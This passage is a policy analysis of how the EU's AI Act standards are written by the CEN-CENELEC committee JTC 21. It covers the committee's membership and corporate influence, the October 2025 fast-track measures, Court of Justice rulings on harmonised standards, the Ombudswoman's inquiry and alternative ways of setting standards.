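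The evidence from New York and Europe doesn't show whether compulsory audits reduce harm. Wright and colleagues concluded that researchers couldn't tell whether New York's law had increased or reduced discrimination. In Europe, negative audit conclusions might have fallen because companies behaved better or because the audits became easier. The Gujarat experiment could distinguish between these explanations because it had a comparison group and random back-checks. Neither New York's law nor the Digital Services Act requires back-checks.

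## Should standards committees decide what the law requires?

Some auditors of Europe's online platforms took their criteria from the companies they were auditing. A standards committee should prevent this, because many groups with different interests have to agree on the criteria in advance. But many committee members work for companies that sell the systems being audited. This problem matters most in the European Union, where the AI Act leaves so much to JTC 21, the joint committee of CEN and CENELEC.

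### The case for committees

Supporters of committees argue that legislators lack the necessary technical knowledge. A parliament can decide that hiring software should be accurate, but few of its members could explain how to draw a test sample or handle mislabelled applicants. Engineers deal with such questions at work. Democracies also delegate decisions to experts in other fields, such as central banking, and even a critical paper, *Democratic Deficits in Global AI Governance*, accepts that such delegation isn't inherently a problem.

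JTC 21 has far more people to call on than the European Commission. In *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, Smith describes hundreds of experts from 35 countries and calls the committee the largest and most inclusive that anyone in the field has seen. When the Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, it mobilised about a dozen officials. They found problems, including with the level of detail in the technical requirements, but a dozen people would have struggled to write the standards themselves.

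Still, the argument from expertise is weaker for AI than it was for boilers. As Smith points out elsewhere, the EU has asked for standards on some subjects that have no state of the art. Commission officials blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise, according to the December issue of ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). According to a presentation in the files of the Council of the EU, many of the committee's experts had also never drafted a standard.

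Supporters also argue that firms follow rules more willingly if they helped to write them. This is plausible, but carmakers sued the American government over a crash-test dummy that their own industry's engineering society had specified. A company may also find a standard easy to follow because it requires little new. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for a long time, said that companies submit their internal policies as material for drafts. His account appears in *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying.

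The trade argument has better evidence. A vendor that sells in thirty countries would rather meet one standard than thirty. At the end of 2023, 35% of CEN's standards and 81% of CENELEC's came directly from ISO or IEC. The Business Software Alliance also wanted California to build on international standards. But common standards work best when governments want the same thing. The Commission refused to accept ISO/IEC 42001 for the AI Act's quality-management duties, so a company that sells high-risk AI in Europe and elsewhere may have to follow two standards.

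### Who sits on JTC 21?

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of the committee's members. Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned JTC 21, then added a few whom other people's posts or conference biographies identified. It found 143:

| Whom they represent | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
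| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

The investigators counted 55% of the members as corporate, a figure that includes both companies and consultancies. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four current employees on the list.

This count is rough because the Commission put the membership at more than 200, so the list covers at most about 70% of it, and the investigators couldn't confirm every person's claim. They saw no reason to expect a bias, but consultants can win clients by advertising their membership, so the LinkedIn data may overstate the share of consultants.

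The committee's own survey, which began in March 2025, found instead that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" make up more than half of the experts, according to the European Commission. Two months before the survey began, the Commission had told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry was still the majority. Both counts could be right if many consultants called themselves independent, because without the consultancies, companies account for only 38% of the LinkedIn list. Outsiders can't check this because the survey results are on a platform that requires a login.

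A headcount is also a poor measure of influence. An officer on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people there followed the work and at most five wrote the text. National delegations hold the votes on JTC 21, and a multinational can join the national standards body in every country where it has a branch. One anonymous expert described people from seven countries who all made similar points and turned out to have the same line manager. Two of the 89 members of Britain's national AI committee came from civil society.

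The EU pays four organisations to represent small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment. They have no vote, but they do have some influence. Small Business Standards, one of the four, leads the working group that wrote EN 18286, the first cited standard.

### Political choices in technical language

A committee can't avoid political choices by describing them as technical. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 50 of the men and 40 of the women are qualified. Software that makes no mistakes would select 50 men and 40 women. If a standard required equal selection rates, the employer would have to turn away ten qualified men, accept ten unqualified women, or do some of each. An engineer can calculate these results, but the calculations don't show which is fair.

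JTC 21 has already had this kind of argument over the definition of risk. An expert who worked on both the European and international committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that ISO/IEC's definition would have let companies weigh people's rights against profit. The expert said nobody had challenged it internationally until Europeans saw what it would mean in a law.

Critics also suspect that consensus favours the least demanding text, because a large company that objects to a strict clause can hold up the whole document. The same expert said that industry lobbying had often limited international AI standards to recommendations. Sebastian Hallensleben, JTC 21's chair at the time, agreed that many participants preferred best practice to enforceable requirements.

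Some companies pushed for ISO/IEC 42001, the easier text, as the European standard on quality management, but JTC 21 eventually agreed to go through it line by line and depart from it where the AI Act required. In October 2025, the working group unanimously approved a separate draft, which became EN 18286 and covers duties that ISO/IEC 42001 lacks. The Commission's power to refuse to cite a standard probably helped, since companies gain little from a weak standard that gives them no legal protection. However, the dispute delayed the start of the work by more than a year, and some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected, without offering proof, that large companies wanted the delay.

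### When a private standard becomes part of EU law

Two rulings by the EU Court of Justice have made it harder to treat harmonised standards as a private matter. The first, *James Elliott* (2016), began when stone under a youth centre in Dublin swelled and damaged the building. The builder sued the supplier, and Ireland's Supreme Court asked the EU court about the European standard for such stone. The EU court held that it could interpret the standard, because a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal forms part of EU law, even though a private body wrote it and firms don't have to follow it. But the standard did not bind Irish judges in deciding a contract dispute.

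If two auditors disagree about what a clause in EN 18286 means, a national court can therefore ask the EU court to interpret it. *James Elliott* also emphasised that the Commission must subject the work of the standards bodies to "detailed monitoring".

The second ruling, *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), concerned public access to standards. Standards bodies usually sell their standards, and two non-profit groups had asked the Commission for copies of four, three on toys and one on nickel. The Commission refused in order to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. The court ruled that an overriding public interest justified disclosure, because people must be able to read the law that applies to them. A rejected job applicant, for example, might need the text of a standard to show that the vendor of the hiring software did not follow it.

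The ruling did not abolish copyright in standards or require anyone to post them online. The Commission accepts that it must disclose a harmonised standard, but only after citing it in the Official Journal. On that reading, it has had to disclose EN 18286 since October 2026 but does not have to disclose the other drafts. Anyone in a member country can comment on a draft during its public enquiry, but outsiders can't read the minutes that would show who asked for a clause or what the committee rejected.

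### The shortcut of October 2025

The standards were so late that the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted two exceptional measures when they met from October 14 to 16, 2025. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish the six most delayed drafts, and the working groups would then receive them "for information and final comments". If national members approved a draft in the public enquiry, CEN and CENELEC could publish it without the usual final vote. The boards had already postponed new projects unrelated to the Commission's request, according to the November issue of the ETUC newsletter.

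Several of the experts leading the AI projects protested within days. In a letter summarised in MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025), they argued that giving the drafts to handpicked experts broke the organisations' internal rules and the core principles of standardisation. A working group that can only comment on a nearly finished text has much less power than one that writes it.

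CEN-CENELEC replied that the measures were temporary, that it had consulted the four publicly funded organisations, and that the enquiry would stay open to everyone. The committee's chair also prepared a plan to address the experts' concerns. But CEN-CENELEC acknowledged that when it skips the final vote, it will deal with comments from the enquiry only in the next version of the standard. If a trade union pointed out during the enquiry that a draft let vendors test hiring software on unusually easy applications, CEN-CENELEC could still publish the draft with that flaw. The Commission could then refuse to cite the standard, but that would depend largely on whether its officials took the comment seriously.

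The measures were supposed to make the standards available by the end of 2026. In late October, EN 18286 was still the only standard with a citation, and its working group had agreed on the draft before the small drafting group was set up. Legislators have since postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which weakens the case for continuing the shortcut.

### The Ombudswoman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory complained about the process to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho opened an inquiry in September 2025. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she observed that CEN and CENELEC would have to make "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones. She also questioned the Commission's statement that it was not responsible for what the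 standards bodies produced or how they produced it.

In its reply of February 2026, the European Commission acknowledged that it has a central role before, during and after the drafting, but said it had no power to interfere in the technical content. Seven of its officials are registered as observers of JTC 21. The Commission could not supply the affiliations of the committee's members, because the committee's platform shows only which national body appointed each expert.

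The complainant wanted rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission objected that this would exclude every company that provides AI systems and deprive the committee of their expertise. That is a good reason not to copy the conflict rule, but it doesn't justify keeping affiliations secret, because JTC 21 could publish each member's employer and each consultant's clients without excluding anyone. The Commission also worried about the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model, but people buy standards for the text, so publishing the membership list should not reduce sales.

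Anjinho wrote again in April 2026, noting in the European Ombudsman's letter *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* that the Court of Justice had not decided whether the public interest also requires access to minutes and lists of participants.

The inquiry ended on November 25, 2026, with a finding of no maladministration, according to the case record published with the reply from the European Commission (2026). Two days later, the European Ombudsman announced that Anjinho had nevertheless asked the Commission to make the development of the AI standards more transparent. The Commission does not appear to have answered publicly yet, and the Ombudswoman can't force it to comply.

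### What the alternatives would cost

The Commission could write the specifications itself under Article 41 of the AI Act. This would make a public institution answerable for the text, but the Commission would need many more technical staff or experts borrowed from the same companies. In February 2026 it had no plans to write specifications, though it said it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

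A permanent, specialised regulator could write the standards, as the American road-safety agency does for cars. It could build expertise over years and explain its choices in public. But it would have to compete with AI companies for engineers and would be exposed to politics. The White House told NIST which subjects to remove from its AI framework, and the commission that sets voting-machine standards has had no commissioners since July.

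Paying for more public-interest experts would be cheaper. The EU gives the four organisations about €4.2 million a year in total for their work on all kinds of standards. To match the 54 company representatives on the LinkedIn list, civil society would need 41 more people. At an assumed €100,000 each, they would cost €4.1 million a year, which would nearly double that budget but is tiny beside what companies spend on AI. These experts would still lack votes unless they joined national delegations. That may be difficult, because 8 of the 14 member states surveyed in the European Commission's *Workstream 3 NSBs peer-review (including SMEs and civil society inclusiveness)* (2024) had no contact point to help small firms, civil society or academics take part.

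Free publication would let small companies and the public read the rules, but the standards bodies would lose sales. Raising membership fees to compensate could drive away the small organisations that committees already lack, so governments would probably have to cover the lost income. ISO and IEC might also resist free publication of European standards that reproduce their text. The EU may get a chance to settle some of these issues, because the European Commission (2026) has surveyed companies about a possible revision of the EU's general law on standardisation.

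Another option is to divide the work, as Britain does with monetary policy, where the government sets the inflation target and the central bank chooses the interest rate. For hiring software, a committee could define a wrong rejection and write the test, while elected officials, or a regulator answerable to them, decided how many wrong rejections to allow. The officials would then have to defend a number in public, which the EU's legislators avoided when they wrote "appropriate" into the AI Act.
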